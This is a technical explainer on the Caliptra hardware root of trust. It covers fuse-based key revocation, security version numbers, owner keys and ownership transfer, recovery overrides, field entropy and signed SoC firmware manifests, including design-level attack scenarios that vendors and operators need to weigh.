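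Caliptra itself still works with one hash and one set of masks at a time. The MCU's ROM supplies them, but the guide doesn't specify how the ROM chooses among the 16 hashes.

With these extra lists, a vendor that has revoked all four elliptic-curve keys in list 0 could switch the chip to list 1, whose masks are still blank. It could do the same after a break-in that exposed every key in list 0. A chip in passive mode has this option only if the vendor designs something similar.

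The vendor should still prepare all of its lists before the chip ships. The guide assigns all 16 hashes to the manufacturing stage and leaves only the masks for later. A vendor might be able to add a list in the field, because hashes 1 to 15 are in a separate section of fuse memory that it could leave unlocked. The guide is advisory, so practice may differ between vendors.

Separate masks also mean that if the same key appears in two lists, the vendor has to revoke it in both. Switching to list 1 doesn't disable the keys in list 0. If an attacker can make the MCU's ROM select list 0 again, any unrevoked key there works again. The vendor can prevent this by burning the remaining bits of list 0's masks after the switch, but this works fully only if the last slot is revocable. Otherwise the vendor needs some irreversible way to retire the whole list. The fuse map includes a validity field for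 the vendor hashes that might serve this purpose, but the guide doesn't define its use.

### The security version number

Revoking a key is a clumsy way to block one bad release, because it blocks every other release signed with the same key and uses up one of four slots. The SVN solves this problem. It is a number that the vendor puts into each firmware image and raises when a release fixes a serious security flaw. The fuses hold the lowest SVN that the chip accepts. The ROM compares the two and continues only if

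firmware SVN ≥ fuse SVN.

If the fuse value is 4, firmware with SVN 4 or 5 passes, and firmware with SVN 3 fails even if its signatures are valid. An attacker can't change the SVN in an old image because the vendor's signature protects it.

The fuse field is 128 bits wide, and the counter burns one more bit at each step, so it can take 128 steps. An ordinary binary counter wouldn't work in fuses, because going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would mean turning a burned bit back into a 0. CHIPS Alliance requires room for a count of at least 64 and expects vendors to use the feature sparingly. At two increases a year, 64 steps would last 32 years.

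Version 1 of Caliptra had a second fuse field, 32 bits wide, for the FMC's own SVN. Version 2.0 made that field obsolete, and a single SVN now covers the FMC and the runtime firmware.

Publishing a release with a higher SVN doesn't raise the number in the fuses. That takes a separate step on every chip, so an operator can install a release with SVN 4, run it for a few weeks and go back to SVN 3 if the new release causes trouble. Once satisfied, the operator raises the fuse value to 4 and can no longer go back to SVN 3. CHIPS Alliance calls this combination of strict blocking and optional rollback a critical capability for the largest cloud companies. The order matters, as it does with the masks, because if the fuse value is raised before the new release is in a machine's storage, the chip rejects its firmware at the next cold boot.

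Another fuse turns the SVN check off completely. It exists for vendors that prefer to manage firmware storage and old versions with a separate security chip on the server board. The main specification allows the vendor to burn it at the factory or later in the field, while the Subsystem's reference fuse map lists it only among the factory fuses. Fixing the fuse's value at the factory is safer, because if the fuse stays writable in service, an attacker who can burn that single bit can permanently remove the protection and then load any genuine release with a known flaw.

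### Secrets that depend on the SVN

To supplement the fuses, the ROM gives the firmware a secret key that depends on the firmware's SVN. Firmware with a lower SVN can't compute the keys of firmware with a higher one. CHIPS Alliance calls this a key ladder.

At cold boot, the ROM derives a starting key from a secret that is unique to the chip. It then applies a one-way function to the key, repeating this as many times as the difference between the highest possible SVN and the firmware's SVN. If the highest possible SVN is 128, the numbers come out as follows:

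| Firmware's SVN | Applications of the one-way function |
|---|---|
| 5 | 123 |
| 4 | 124 |
| 3 | 125 |

Firmware with SVN 4 can get the SVN 3 key by applying the function once more, so it can still decrypt data that the previous release encrypted. But firmware with SVN 3 would have to run the function backward to get the SVN 4 key, which is infeasible. An attacker who boots the flawed SVN 3 release therefore can't decrypt customer data that the SVN 4 release encrypted with its key, even if nobody has raised the minimum SVN in the fuses. The old release still runs in that case, because the ladder doesn't prevent rollback.

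The ROM also tracks the lowest SVN that has run since the last cold boot. If an operator uses hitless updates to go from SVN 4 down to SVN 3 and back up to SVN 4, the firmware gets only the SVN 3 key until the next cold boot. This keeps newer secrets away from a chip that has recently run flawed firmware.

### A stolen key and a flawed release compared

The following example shows what each mechanism stops. A vendor moves from slot 0 to slot 1 after a thief steals its slot 0 keys. The vendor later finds a flaw in a release it signed with slot 1 at SVN 3, so it publishes a corrected release, also signed with slot 1, at SVN 4. The thief signs a malicious image with the slot 0 keys and gives it SVN 99.

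| Image | Only slot 0 revoked | Only minimum SVN 4 set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's image: slot 0, SVN 99 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Flawed release: slot 1, SVN 3 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Corrected release: slot 1, SVN 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

A thief with the signing keys can get past the SVN check by writing any SVN into the header or table of contents before signing. The revocation mask doesn't block the flawed release, because the vendor still uses the key that signed it. The vendor could revoke the key in slot 1 as well, but it would then have to re-sign the corrected release with the key in slot 2 and would have only two elliptic-curve keys left.

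A vendor therefore needs the masks to respond to a key theft and the SVN to respond to a bug. After a theft, it may need both. If the vendor re-signs an older release with slot 1 so that operators can return to it, the masks no longer block that release, and only its SVN can keep it from running on a chip if a flaw is later found in it.

### Who may burn the fuses

CHIPS Alliance requires every SoC to support burning certain fuses after the chip has gone into service, including the three revocation masks and the minimum SVN. The SoC must also authorize these changes to prevent denial-of-service attacks. The specification doesn't define how, so the security of the masks depends on a mechanism that each vendor designs.

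The specification doesn't say who should control these fuses, either. Its fuse map names the device's owner as the party that programs a different field, a random value the owner can add to the chip's identity, but it describes the masks and the SVN only as "in-field programmable". In practice, revocation usually needs both the vendor, which knows that a key has leaked and can sign replacement firmware, and the operator, which has the machines. If an operator ignores the vendor's warning, the leaked key stays valid on that operator's chips unless the vendor's firmware includes a way to burn the fuses.

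An attacker who gets past the authorization could do several kinds of damage:

- Burning every bit of the elliptic-curve mask would disable the chip permanently if the last slot is revocable and the SoC can't switch to another list. No firmware update could repair it.
- Raising the minimum SVN to its highest value would make the chip reject its current firmware at the next cold boot. The vendor could rescue the chip by signing a release with the highest SVN, but the counter would have no steps left for blocking later flaws.
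- An attacker who has stolen the slot 0 keys could burn the bits for all of the other revocable slots. If the last slot is revocable too, the stolen keys would be the only ones the chip accepts from that list, and the vendor's replacement firmware would fail.
- Locking the masks would prevent any further revocation. The provisioning guide by CHIPS Alliance explains that each section of the fuse memory has a digest field, and that writing to this field locks the section against later changes.

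Microchip's *Revocation Table* covers the same problem in general terms and gives access control as the security objective for a revocation table, because unauthorized changes could invalidate good keys and stop the device from booting. In the example from Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, only the boot code can write to the table. Digi describes a stricter default, in which the revocation fuses are write-protected on finished devices. This protects against sabotage, but revoking a key then takes extra preparation, which makes it harder to respond quickly to a theft.

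A Caliptra vendor could choose any of these approaches, or it could have the chip accept a revocation command only with a valid signature. The signing key should not be one that the command might have to revoke. If the key in slot 0 could authorize changes to the masks by itself, someone who stole it could disable the vendor's reserve keys before the vendor revoked the stolen one.

### What the MCU firmware provides

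In subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance allows the vendor to do this work in the MCU's runtime firmware, which is convenient because the vendor can update that firmware and adapt it to the chip. The firmware could also enforce the right order during a rotation. For example, a routine that burns bit 0 only after the chip has booted from slot 1 would prevent operators from burning the fuse too early.

According to CHIPS Alliance, test equipment at the factory can write the fuses directly through the chip's debug port, or it can load special MCU firmware into memory to write them. The project is developing a reference procedure for factory provisioning, with supporting tools and firmware. Factory provisioning is easier than revocation in the field because it happens under the manufacturer's supervision, before the chip reaches a customer.

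A fuse controller handles writes to the fuses. The ROM specification lists the steps for writing one value, the secret from which the chip derives its identity. The ROM waits until the controller is idle, writes the data and the address into the controller's registers, and issues a write command. It waits for the controller to finish before writing the next part of the secret. Depending on the type of fuse, the SoC may also have to raise the supply voltage.

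Authorization in the MCU's firmware can be bypassed if the vendor's keys have leaked. A thief who gets forged Caliptra firmware onto a chip can use it to approve forged MCU firmware that omits the vendor's checks on fuse commands. Unless the hardware prevents it, the thief can then burn the bits of the vendor's reserve keys before the vendor burns the bit of the stolen one. A restriction like the one in Microchip's example would prevent this, provided that the boot code is in ROM, which forged firmware can't change. The ROM would then have to check each revocation request itself, using a procedure that the vendor fixes before manufacture and can't correct later.

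## Owner keys and the transfer of ownership

At a cold boot, the owner's signatures on the firmware protect against an intruder only if the chip has a hash of the owner's public keys to check against the keys in the firmware file. CHIPS Alliance makes that hash optional.

### Two signers, one header

The owner signs the same header as the vendor, with the same two kinds of key, so each firmware file carries four signatures. The ROM rejects the file if any of the four is invalid.

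The owner can sign the code without changing or rebuilding it. A cloud provider can test a vendor's new release for a month and add its signatures only when it is satisfied. The vendor can also decline to sign a change that the provider wants. New firmware therefore needs signatures from both parties, which CHIPS Alliance calls "dual signature verification of equal imposition".

These vetoes cover only new firmware. Once both parties have signed a release, neither can withdraw its signatures, and the chip keeps accepting that release until someone revokes the vendor's key, raises the minimum SVN or changes the owner hash. An owner can also return to any earlier vendor release that the fuses still allow by adding its own signatures to the vendor's.

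In practice, the vendor and the owner don't have equal control, because a chip may have no owner hash. On such a chip, the vendor can create its own owner key, sign the firmware header as both vendor and owner, and run that firmware at the next cold boot.

### What the owner hash changes

If the SoC supplies an owner hash, the ROM rejects any firmware file whose owner keys don't match it. Without an owner hash, the ROM accepts whatever owner keys the file contains, reports them in attestation, and keeps using them until the next cold boot.

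The table shows what this means for people who have the chip or some of the keys.

| Attempt at a cold boot | With an owner hash | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the chip and signs a genuine vendor release with the thief's own owner keys | Rejected | Accepted |
| A thief steals the chip along with firmware that the owner has signed | Accepted | Accepted |
| A buyer gets the chip from a reseller and signs a vendor release with the buyer's own keys | Rejected | Accepted |
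| The vendor signs in both roles | Rejected | Accepted |
| An intruder steals the owner's private keys and signs a flawed vendor release that the fuses still allow | Accepted | Accepted |

A stolen chip with an owner hash can still run the firmware that was on the machine, but the thief can't install anything the owner hasn't signed, including later security fixes. An honest buyer has the same problem if the seller's hash is in ordinary fuses, because the seller must sign every update and may have lost interest or gone out of business.

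A chip without an owner hash is easy to resell, because the seller's key disappears when the power goes off, but it is just as easy for an intruder to take over. Someone who can write to a machine's firmware storage could replace the current release with an older one from the same vendor, sign it with a new owner key and wait for a power failure. The chip would boot normally, and only its attestation would show the change. An operator that leaves out the owner hash should check each machine's attestation before giving it any work.

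### A single pair of owner keys

CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes the owner hash as covering a list of keys, but the data structure in the code holds only one pair of keys. One line in the overview of the 2.1 ROM specification also mentions owner "key descriptors", but the file layout has no field for them.

CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, the design document for changing owners in the Caliptra Subsystem, confirms that the hash covers a single pair. It gives the formula for a different key hash and describes the format as identical to that of the owner hash:

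owner hash = SHA-384(96-byte elliptic-curve key, followed by 2,592-byte post-quantum key)

A vendor should therefore plan for a single pair of keys and treat the list as something the released firmware doesn't support.

The owner has no reserve slots or revocation mask, and replacing either key changes the hash. If an intruder steals both private keys and the hash is in fuses, the owner can't revoke the keys as a vendor can. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* leaves rotation of the fused hash to a platform-specific mechanism.

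### How the Subsystem records an owner

Device ownership transfer keeps the owner's key outside the fuses, so the key isn't permanently burned into the chip. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote the general specification for the Open Compute Project, and the Caliptra Subsystem has its own version, run by the MCU. The Caliptra project built its version to support the second-hand market. In CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a blog post separate from the design document, the project argues that permanently burned owner keys push usable servers into early retirement. It wants equipment to change hands without the old and new owners having any contact.

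An owner in this scheme has two kinds of keys. The signing key signs firmware, and the lock key controls whether the chip can be released from its owner. The owner can keep the lock key offline because it is needed only to lock or unlock the chip or to replace the signing key.

The MCU stores hashes of both in an ownership record, a small file in ordinary flash memory. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker can read and rewrite this memory. To detect changes, the chip attaches an HMAC to the record. An HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute the right value. The chip derives its key as follows:

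sealing key = KDF(root key, fuse count)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that turns one secret into another. The root key is a secret unique to the chip. The fuse count is the number of bits the chip has burned in a group of fuses reserved for ownership transfer. Each lock or unlock burns one more bit, so an odd count means the chip is locked and an even count means it isn't.

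A record copied from another chip fails the check because the root key is different, and an old record from the same chip fails because the count has changed. When the first owner locks a new chip, the count goes from 0 to 1. Unlocking raises it to 2, and the next owner's lock raises it to 3. If someone then puts the first owner's record back, it fails because the chip now checks it with the key for count 3.

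CHIPS Alliance defines four normal states:

| State | Fuse count | Owner information | What it takes to change the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | Even | None | Access to the command interface |
| Volatile | Even | Signing key in temporary memory | A power-off, then access to the command interface |
| Locked | Odd | Record with signing key and lock key | The private lock key |
| Disabled | Odd | Record with lock key only | The private lock key |

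The disabled state is for owners that don't want to sign firmware but also don't want anyone else to claim the chip. Firmware still needs the vendor's signature. Hillier and Zhang recommend this state only when the vendor has signed all of the device's firmware and configuration.

### Locking and unlocking a chip

Locking a new chip takes several resets. The management component on the server board sends the commands.

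1. It sends the owner's signing key and lock key to the MCU's firmware. The firmware accepts them if the fuse count is even and the chip has no other key in its temporary memory. This command needs no signature.
2. The chip resets without losing power. The MCU's ROM reads the signing key from temporary memory and gives Caliptra the matching owner hash. The chip is now in the volatile state.
3. The management component sends a lock command signed with the private lock key. The MCU's firmware checks the signature, creates the record, seals it with the key for count 1 and writes two copies to flash. It also leaves a request for the new count in temporary memory.
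4. After another reset, the boot code confirms that the requested count is exactly one higher than the current one and that the record is valid. It then burns the fuse and resets the chip again.
5. The chip starts with count 1. The MCU's ROM derives the sealing key, checks the record and passes the owner hash to Caliptra. The lock now survives a power-off.

To unlock the chip, the management component requests a challenge, and the owner signs it with the private lock key. If the signature is valid, the chip burns another fuse at the next reset and erases the record. The signing key stays in temporary memory until the power goes off, after which the chip is ready for its next owner.

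In Hillier and Zhang's scheme, the owner chooses the type of challenge when it locks the chip. A random number is safest, because each signature then works only once. The owner can instead choose a fixed value, so that one signature unlocks a whole fleet. That saves work when thousands of servers are leaving a data center, but anyone who gets hold of the signature can unlock every machine that still uses it.

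The vendor decides whether the ROM or updatable firmware burns the fuses. Attackers can't alter code in the ROM, but the vendor can't fix bugs in it either, and CHIPS Alliance describes fuse-burning code as complex and error-prone. If the vendor uses firmware, that firmware has to block a normal boot while it changes the owner.

### Installing the owner hash

The MCU's ROM may find an owner hash in the ownership record, in a separate set of owner fuses, or in both. If the record is in the locked state, the ROM uses the signing key from the record, even if the fuses contain a different hash. In the disabled and uninitialized states, or if the vendor hasn't included ownership transfer, the ROM uses the hash in the fuses.

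Caliptra's ROM has a command for receiving the hash, INSTALL_OWNER_PK_HASH. The ownership transfer document calls it SET_OWNER_PK_HASH, and the MCU specification describes a write to a register instead. In all three descriptions, the hash arrives before the firmware. Caliptra's ROM stops taking commands when the firmware download begins, so firmware can't use this command to set the owner that Caliptra will check it against.

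The command in step 1 needs no signature, and its listed conditions don't include a check of the owner fuses. As CHIPS Alliance documents the procedure, someone who controls the management component of an unlocked machine could install and lock a different key, and the locked record would override the rightful owner's fuses. An owner can prevent this by locking the chip itself or by choosing a chip whose vendor left out ownership transfer.

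### The first party to claim the chip

Whoever first installs and locks a key on an unclaimed chip becomes its owner, without needing approval from the vendor or the previous owner. This is called trust on first use. Hillier and Zhang chose it because authenticated transfers would be hard to organize for very large fleets, especially when operators first deploy machines or take them out of service. The current owner authorizes only the chip's return to the unclaimed state, so it doesn't need to know who the next owner will be.

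The drawback is that a bad actor may get there first. Hillier and Zhang list several ways this could happen:

- An attacker intercepts chips in transit and locks them. The buyer's firmware doesn't boot, or the chips arrive with firmware that the attacker has chosen.
- An intruder takes over a server's management component and sends the commands from there.
- A customer who rents a machine locks it before leaving.
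- An attacker installs a key just after power-on, before the owner's own equipment has sent the right one. This works only against owners that use the volatile state and send their key again at every start.

On a Caliptra chip, the attacker still can't run code that the vendor hasn't signed. More likely, the buyer ends up with a chip that they can't use or that runs an old, flawed release. Hillier and Zhang rely on attestation to detect a hostile claim and on the vendor's recovery procedure to undo it. A buyer can reduce the risk by checking for an existing lock on delivery, then locking the chip before connecting it to anything else.

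The separate lock key also allows two parties to split control of a machine. Hillier and Zhang sketch an arrangement in which a tenant holds the signing key and the machine's owner holds the lock key. The tenant could then decide which firmware runs during the rental, and the owner could take the machine back afterward. Hillier and Zhang say this use is still under discussion.

### Replacing the signing key

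Hillier and Zhang define a command that lets an owner switch to a new signing key without giving up the chip. The owner signs the command with the lock key. The chip stays locked throughout, so nobody else can claim it.

CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes another method, in which an owner can put a 128-byte header in front of the MCU's firmware, with up to eight instructions to lock, unlock, rotate or disable. The MCU's ROM carries out these instructions before it starts the firmware. Rotation burns two fuses, which changes the sealing key but keeps the number of burned fuses odd, and the ROM then seals a new record. The ROM skips any instruction it has already carried out, so the owner can leave the header in place.

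This method is convenient for a large fleet, but it weakens the separation between the two keys. The header has no field for a signature with the lock key. Instead, the signatures that cover the MCU's firmware authorize the header, so someone who can sign that firmware could unlock the chip without the lock key. The feature is optional, so an owner that keeps its lock key offline should ask whether the vendor has turned it on.

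A power failure can also leave the fuses and the record mismatched. When locking, the ROM writes the record before it burns the fuse, so if the power fails in between, the chip is still unlocked and can try again. Rotation is riskier because the ROM burns both fuses before it writes the new record. If the power fails after the first burn, the old record no longer matches and the chip needs recovery. Unlocking through the header is similarly vulnerable if the power fails after the ROM writes a new record but before it burns the fuse that makes the record valid.

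### Recovery and the vendor's override

If the record of a locked chip is missing or damaged, the MCU's ROM tries to recover it. If it can't, it stops with a fatal error rather than accepting any owner. Anyone who can erase the flash can therefore put the chip out of service, but can't take it over that way.

The simplest remedy is to restore a backup. The management component sends a saved copy of the record, and the chip checks it with the current sealing key. If the check succeeds, the ROM writes the copy to flash and restarts with the same owner. This burns no fuse, but a copy made before the last lock or rotation won't work.

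Without a usable backup, the vendor can remove the owner. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* specifies the exchange over I3C, a connection between chips on the server board:

1. The management component sends the vendor's public recovery keys, one elliptic-curve and one ML-DSA.
2. The ROM hashes them and compares the result with a recovery hash in the fuses. If they match, it replies with a random 48-byte challenge.
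3. The vendor signs the challenge with both private keys.
4. The ROM checks the hash again, so that nobody can swap the keys between messages, and verifies both signatures.
5. It burns one ownership fuse and writes an empty record. The chip restarts without an owner.

The same procedure helps an owner that has lost its private lock key. The chip still boots the owner's firmware, but the owner can no longer unlock the chip or resell it. In CHIPS Alliance's reference design, the ROM offers the override only after it finds that the record is missing or damaged, so a repair shop would first have to erase an intact record.

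The vendor therefore keeps considerable power over a locked chip. With the recovery keys and access to the board, it can remove any owner's lock without that owner's consent. If the owner fuses are blank, it can then sign firmware as both vendor and owner and run it. Hillier and Zhang wanted repairs to work without the owner's approval, partly because owners make mistakes with their keys. They also suggested letting an owner switch off the override when locking the chip, but vendors don't have to offer this. In the reference design, the override is off only if the recovery hash in the fuses is all zeros. In that case, the chip can't boot if its record is lost and there is no backup.

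Stolen recovery keys would let a thief remove locks from every chip with the matching hash. The reference fuse map has space for only one recovery hash and no way to revoke it. CHIPS Alliance suggests that vendors who need to rotate recovery keys add more slots and a revocation mask.

A vendor should check two details before relying on the override. First, the reference ROM hashes the recovery keys in a different byte order from the one CHIPS Alliance documents, and the correction is still pending. If a vendor burned the documented value into a chip with the current ROM, the override would never work. Second, CHIPS Alliance lists another command, DOT_RECOVERY_REQUEST, which creates a new record and leaves the chip locked. The only authentication it lists for this command is a match with the hash of the vendor's public keys. Public keys aren't secret, so the vendor should confirm in the code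 that the command also requires a signature.

### What the next owner inherits

Unlocking removes the old owner's keys but doesn't reset the other fuses. When a chip is resold, the vendor keys the previous owner revoked stay revoked, and the minimum SVN it set still applies. Hillier and Zhang want the minimum SVN to return to the vendor's baseline at each transfer, so that every owner can set its own policy. Caliptra's fuses can't do that, because a burned bit can't be reset. For most buyers this is an advantage, since old firmware with known flaws stays blocked, but a buyer whose software depends on an older release can't go back to it.

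The ownership fuses can also run out. CHIPS Alliance says a group of 128 bits allows 256 changes of state, but by its own rule of one bit per change, it allows only 128, or 64 cycles of locking and unlocking. An owner that locks the chip, rotates its key twice and unlocks it again uses six bits, so the chip could have 21 such owners. Once all 128 bits are used, the count is even and nobody can lock the chip again.

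### Ownership transfer in OpenTitan

OpenTitan gives the current owner more say over who owns the chip next. Its draft protocol lets the owner unlock a chip either for anyone or only for a buyer whose public key the owner names in the signed unlock command. With the second option, a thief who intercepts the chip on the way to the buyer can't claim it. The new owner then loads its own configuration and firmware, and can confirm that the firmware boots before sending the command that makes the transfer final. Separate keys authorize the configuration, the unlocking and this last step. The ownership information is in the chip's flash memory, so transfers don't use up fuses. The manufacturer has no part in an ordinary transfer under this protocol, but a chip that ends up with no valid owner needs help from the company that configured it for sale. *Ownership Transfer*, another OpenTitan specification,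 is stricter and requires the chip's creator or the current owner to endorse the new owner's keys.

### Field entropy

An owner can also change a chip's identity by programming random bits, called field entropy, into fuses reserved for this purpose. This protects against someone who learned the chip's factory secret before the owner received the chip. It does not affect which firmware the chip accepts.

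Caliptra derives two identities in sequence. The factory identity (IDevID) comes from the secret that the vendor puts into the fuses, and it never changes. The local identity (LDevID) comes from the factory identity's secret and the field entropy, which consists of random bits that the owner can program. At each cold boot, the ROM combines these two inputs with an HMAC, derives a key pair from the result and signs a certificate for it with the factory identity's private key. If the owner programs new random bits, the local identity changes at the next cold boot.

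If a factory employee copies a chip's secrets, the employee can compute its factory identity and impersonate it. But after the owner programs field entropy in its own facility, the copied secrets are no longer enough to compute the chip's local identity.

This works only if the owner registers the new identity carefully. The employee could use the copied factory identity to sign a certificate for a fake local one, and the certificate would look genuine. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to rely on the factory identity alone when they first register a chip, and to protect that step from remote interception. Afterward, the owner should accept only the local identity on its list, even if the factory identity has signed a certificate for another one. No general service exists for revoking these certificates, so the owner has to maintain the list or revoke a certificate authority further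 up the chain.

Field entropy has two 16-byte slots, and the owner may fill both, one or neither. CHIPS Alliance designed the feature mainly for buyers of new chips and doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find an empty slot. Without an empty slot, the chip's identity still works, but the buyer can't renew it. An owner retiring or transferring a chip can use a command in Caliptra's ROM to overwrite the field entropy, the factory secret or both with ones. Overwriting the field entropy removes the local identity that the seller registered, but it doesn't give the buyer an empty slot. Overwriting the factory secret destroys the identity that the vendor certified.

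The owner's signing key and the field entropy can change independently. Replacing the signing key doesn't change the local identity, and programming field entropy doesn't change the owner hash or the set of firmware files that the chip accepts. Selling the chip may involve changing both, because unlocking it leaves the field entropy in place.

For versions 2.0 and 2.1, CHIPS Alliance lets the vendor decide how to form the root key protecting the ownership record. Caliptra's ROM can derive long-lived secrets from either identity. If a vendor bases the root key on the local identity, programming field entropy on a locked chip changes the sealing key, and the chip no longer accepts its own record. Programming field entropy also makes data encrypted with keys tied to the firmware's SVN unreadable, because those keys are derived from the local identity too. An owner that wants to use field entropy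 should program it when the chip arrives, before locking the chip or storing anything on it.

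## Signed manifests for the rest of the chip's firmware

The firmware manifest that the ROM checks at a cold boot covers only Caliptra's own code. An accelerator runs much more firmware, including the MCU's and the code for the small processors that manage other parts of the chip. In versions 1.0 and 1.1, Caliptra could verify a signature on one of these other firmware images if the SoC sent it the key and the signature. The vendor had to decide which keys to trust and make sure the image was loaded safely, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* explains.

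Version 1.2 introduced the SoC manifest, a signed list of up to 127 other images that may run on the chip. Caliptra's runtime firmware verifies the signatures and keeps the list in its own memory. Before running an image, the SoC requests authorization, and Caliptra checks the image's hash against the list.

### Separate keys for the list

A new release of any image changes the list, so the vendor and the owner may have to sign lists far more often than they sign Caliptra's firmware. CHIPS Alliance created separate manifest keys for signing the list, to limit use of the firmware-signing keys. Each party has two manifest keys, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum.

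The vendor uses its firmware-signing keys to sign its manifest keys once, a step called an endorsement in the specification. It can then return the firmware-signing keys to storage and sign later lists with the manifest keys alone. The owner does the same with its own keys.

### What the manifest contains

The sizes below are sums of the field sizes in CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, the reference for the file format.

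| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fields | 20 | Marker, total size, format version, SVN, flags |
| Vendor section | 7,412 | Vendor's manifest keys and their endorsements |
| Owner section | 7,412 | Owner's manifest keys and their endorsements |
| List signatures | 9,448 | Two by the vendor, two by the owner |
| List | 4, plus 76 per image | Number of images, then one entry for each |

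A full list of 127 images makes a file of 33,948 bytes, most of it keys and signatures.

Each entry contains the image's hash, an identifier that the vendor chooses, and the addresses where the chip places the image during an update and for execution. It also has flags, one of which turns off the hash comparison for that image. When that flag is set, Caliptra approves any file that the chip presents under that identifier. A reviewer has to check this flag as well as the hashes, because one entry with the flag set lets unknown code onto the chip.

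The runtime specification describes a manifest with a different opening marker and no SVN field, so a vendor has to match its signing tool to the runtime release on its chips.

### From the fuse to an image

An image on the list needs no signature of its own. For a memory controller's firmware, the vendor's chain of trust has four links:

1. The vendor hash in the fuses confirms the key descriptors, and these confirm the vendor's firmware-signing keys.
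2. The firmware-signing keys verify the endorsements. According to CHIPS Alliance, these typically cover the format version, the SVN, the flags and the vendor's manifest keys.
3. The manifest keys verify the vendor's signatures over the list.
4. The list contains the hash of the memory controller's firmware.

The owner's firmware-signing keys endorse its manifest keys, which sign the same list. This chain starts from a stored hash only if the chip has an owner hash. When both the vendor and the owner must sign the list, Caliptra verifies eight signatures: four endorsements of the manifest keys and four signatures over the list.

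### When the vendor doesn't sign the list

The vendor always has to endorse the manifest. Caliptra also requires the vendor's signatures on the list if a flag in the manifest's opening fields is set. To waive them, the vendor clears the flag, fills its manifest key fields with zeros and endorses the result. The owner alone then chooses the firmware, and according to CHIPS Alliance, the vendor gives up enforcing any specific image. An owner can't clear the flag alone, because that would invalidate the vendor's endorsement.

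Caliptra requires the owner's signatures in both cases.

A vendor should be careful about waiving its signature for even one customer. The fields that the endorsement typically covers don't identify a customer or a chip, so any owner whose chips trust the same vendor keys could copy the endorsement into its own manifest. To limit the waiver to one customer, the vendor would need separate firmware-signing keys for that customer's chips.

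### The boot sequence in subsystem mode

In subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance puts the manifest between Caliptra's firmware and everything else:

1. The MCU's ROM passes the fuse values and any owner hash to Caliptra and tells it to download firmware.
2. Caliptra's ROM receives Caliptra's firmware from the server board's management component, checks it and starts it.
3. Caliptra's runtime firmware receives the SoC manifest over the same interface and verifies it.
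4. The runtime firmware loads the MCU's firmware into the MCU's memory and checks it against the list.
5. If the check succeeds, the runtime firmware sets an execution-control bit, a hardware signal that the MCU's firmware is ready.
6. The MCU's ROM, which has been waiting for this bit, resets the MCU, and the MCU restarts in its new firmware.
7. The MCU's firmware loads the remaining images and requests authorization for each one before letting it run.

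Caliptra releases the MCU's firmware itself, but it relies on that firmware to request authorization for the remaining images and act on the result. An intruder can't simply install MCU firmware that skips this step, because the MCU's firmware must also be listed in the signed manifest.

Version 2.1 also allows encrypted MCU firmware. Caliptra loads the encrypted file but leaves the execution-control bit at 0. The MCU's ROM supplies a decryption key, has Caliptra decrypt the file in place and then requests activation. This request skips the checks of an ordinary update, so CHIPS Alliance allows it only if the boot began with an encrypted file and the bit is still 0.

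### Checking one image

The MCU's firmware first requests the image's entry from Caliptra to get the address for the image. It then copies the image there and sends Caliptra the authorization command AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH. Caliptra hashes the image, compares the result with the entry and returns one of three codes: the image is authorized, it is not authorized, or its hash doesn't match. The second code presumably means that the identifier isn't on the list, and the third that the list has a different hash for it.

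The codes for "authorized" and "not authorized" differ in all 32 bits, as do the ROM's two results for an ML-DSA signature, and this protects them against glitches. The mismatch code differs from the "authorized" code in only 15 bits, but that is still far more than a small disturbance would change.

By default, Caliptra also records the hash for attestation, though the caller can turn this off.

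The caller can also send a hash of the image instead of having Caliptra read it. This is riskier, because compromised code could send the hash of an approved image and then run a different one. Even when Caliptra reads the image from memory, the vendor must prevent changes to it between the check and the start of execution.

An entry can also assign an execution-control bit to the image. If the vendor connects that bit to the reset line of the processor that runs the image, the processor can't start until Caliptra sets the bit. Without that connection, only the MCU's firmware prevents the image from running.

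### Passive mode

In passive mode, the vendor's own security engine sends the manifest and the authorization requests. Caliptra returns the same three codes but cannot make the engine act on them. CHIPS Alliance leaves it up to the engine whether to provide a manifest and whether to enforce the result.

The engine can use the list in two ways. It can rely on Caliptra's result instead of checking signatures itself, which saves the vendor from building a second system of keys. Or it can verify each image with its own keys and then request Caliptra's approval, so an intruder who steals the engine's signing keys still can't run an image that isn't on the list. The specification compares this second arrangement to multi-factor authentication.

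A vendor could write its engine's ROM to halt the chip whenever Caliptra rejects an image, which would make the list binding in passive mode too. But a buyer would have to examine the vendor's ROM to confirm this, because Caliptra's open-source code is the same whether or not the ROM halts the chip.

### Replacing a manifest key

The fuses contain no hash of the manifest keys and no revocation mask for them. To replace its manifest keys, a vendor generates a new pair, endorses it with the firmware-signing keys, uses it to sign the list and sends out the new manifest. The owner has to sign the list again if its contents have changed. Replacing the keys doesn't require burning a fuse, and the vendor can do it as often as its firmware-signing keys can sign.

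A chip can also receive a new manifest in an update while running, but replacing the vendor's firmware-signing keys requires a cold boot.

The manifest has no field for a key slot, so its endorsement presumably has to match the vendor keys that signed the running Caliptra firmware. If a vendor moves that firmware from slot 0 to slot 1, it should release a newly endorsed manifest at the same time. Otherwise, the chip could start Caliptra's firmware and then reject the manifest, leaving the MCU without firmware. A new owner also has to endorse its own manifest keys and sign the list before the chip can finish booting.

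Replacing a key is enough if it is merely old. If someone has stolen the key, its old endorsement is still a valid signature, so the thief can combine it with their own list.

### Blocking old manifests

Like Caliptra's firmware, the manifest has an SVN, and the fuses store a separate minimum for it. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* allots 16 bytes to this minimum, enough for 128 steps. The MCU's firmware has no SVN of its own and uses the manifest's.

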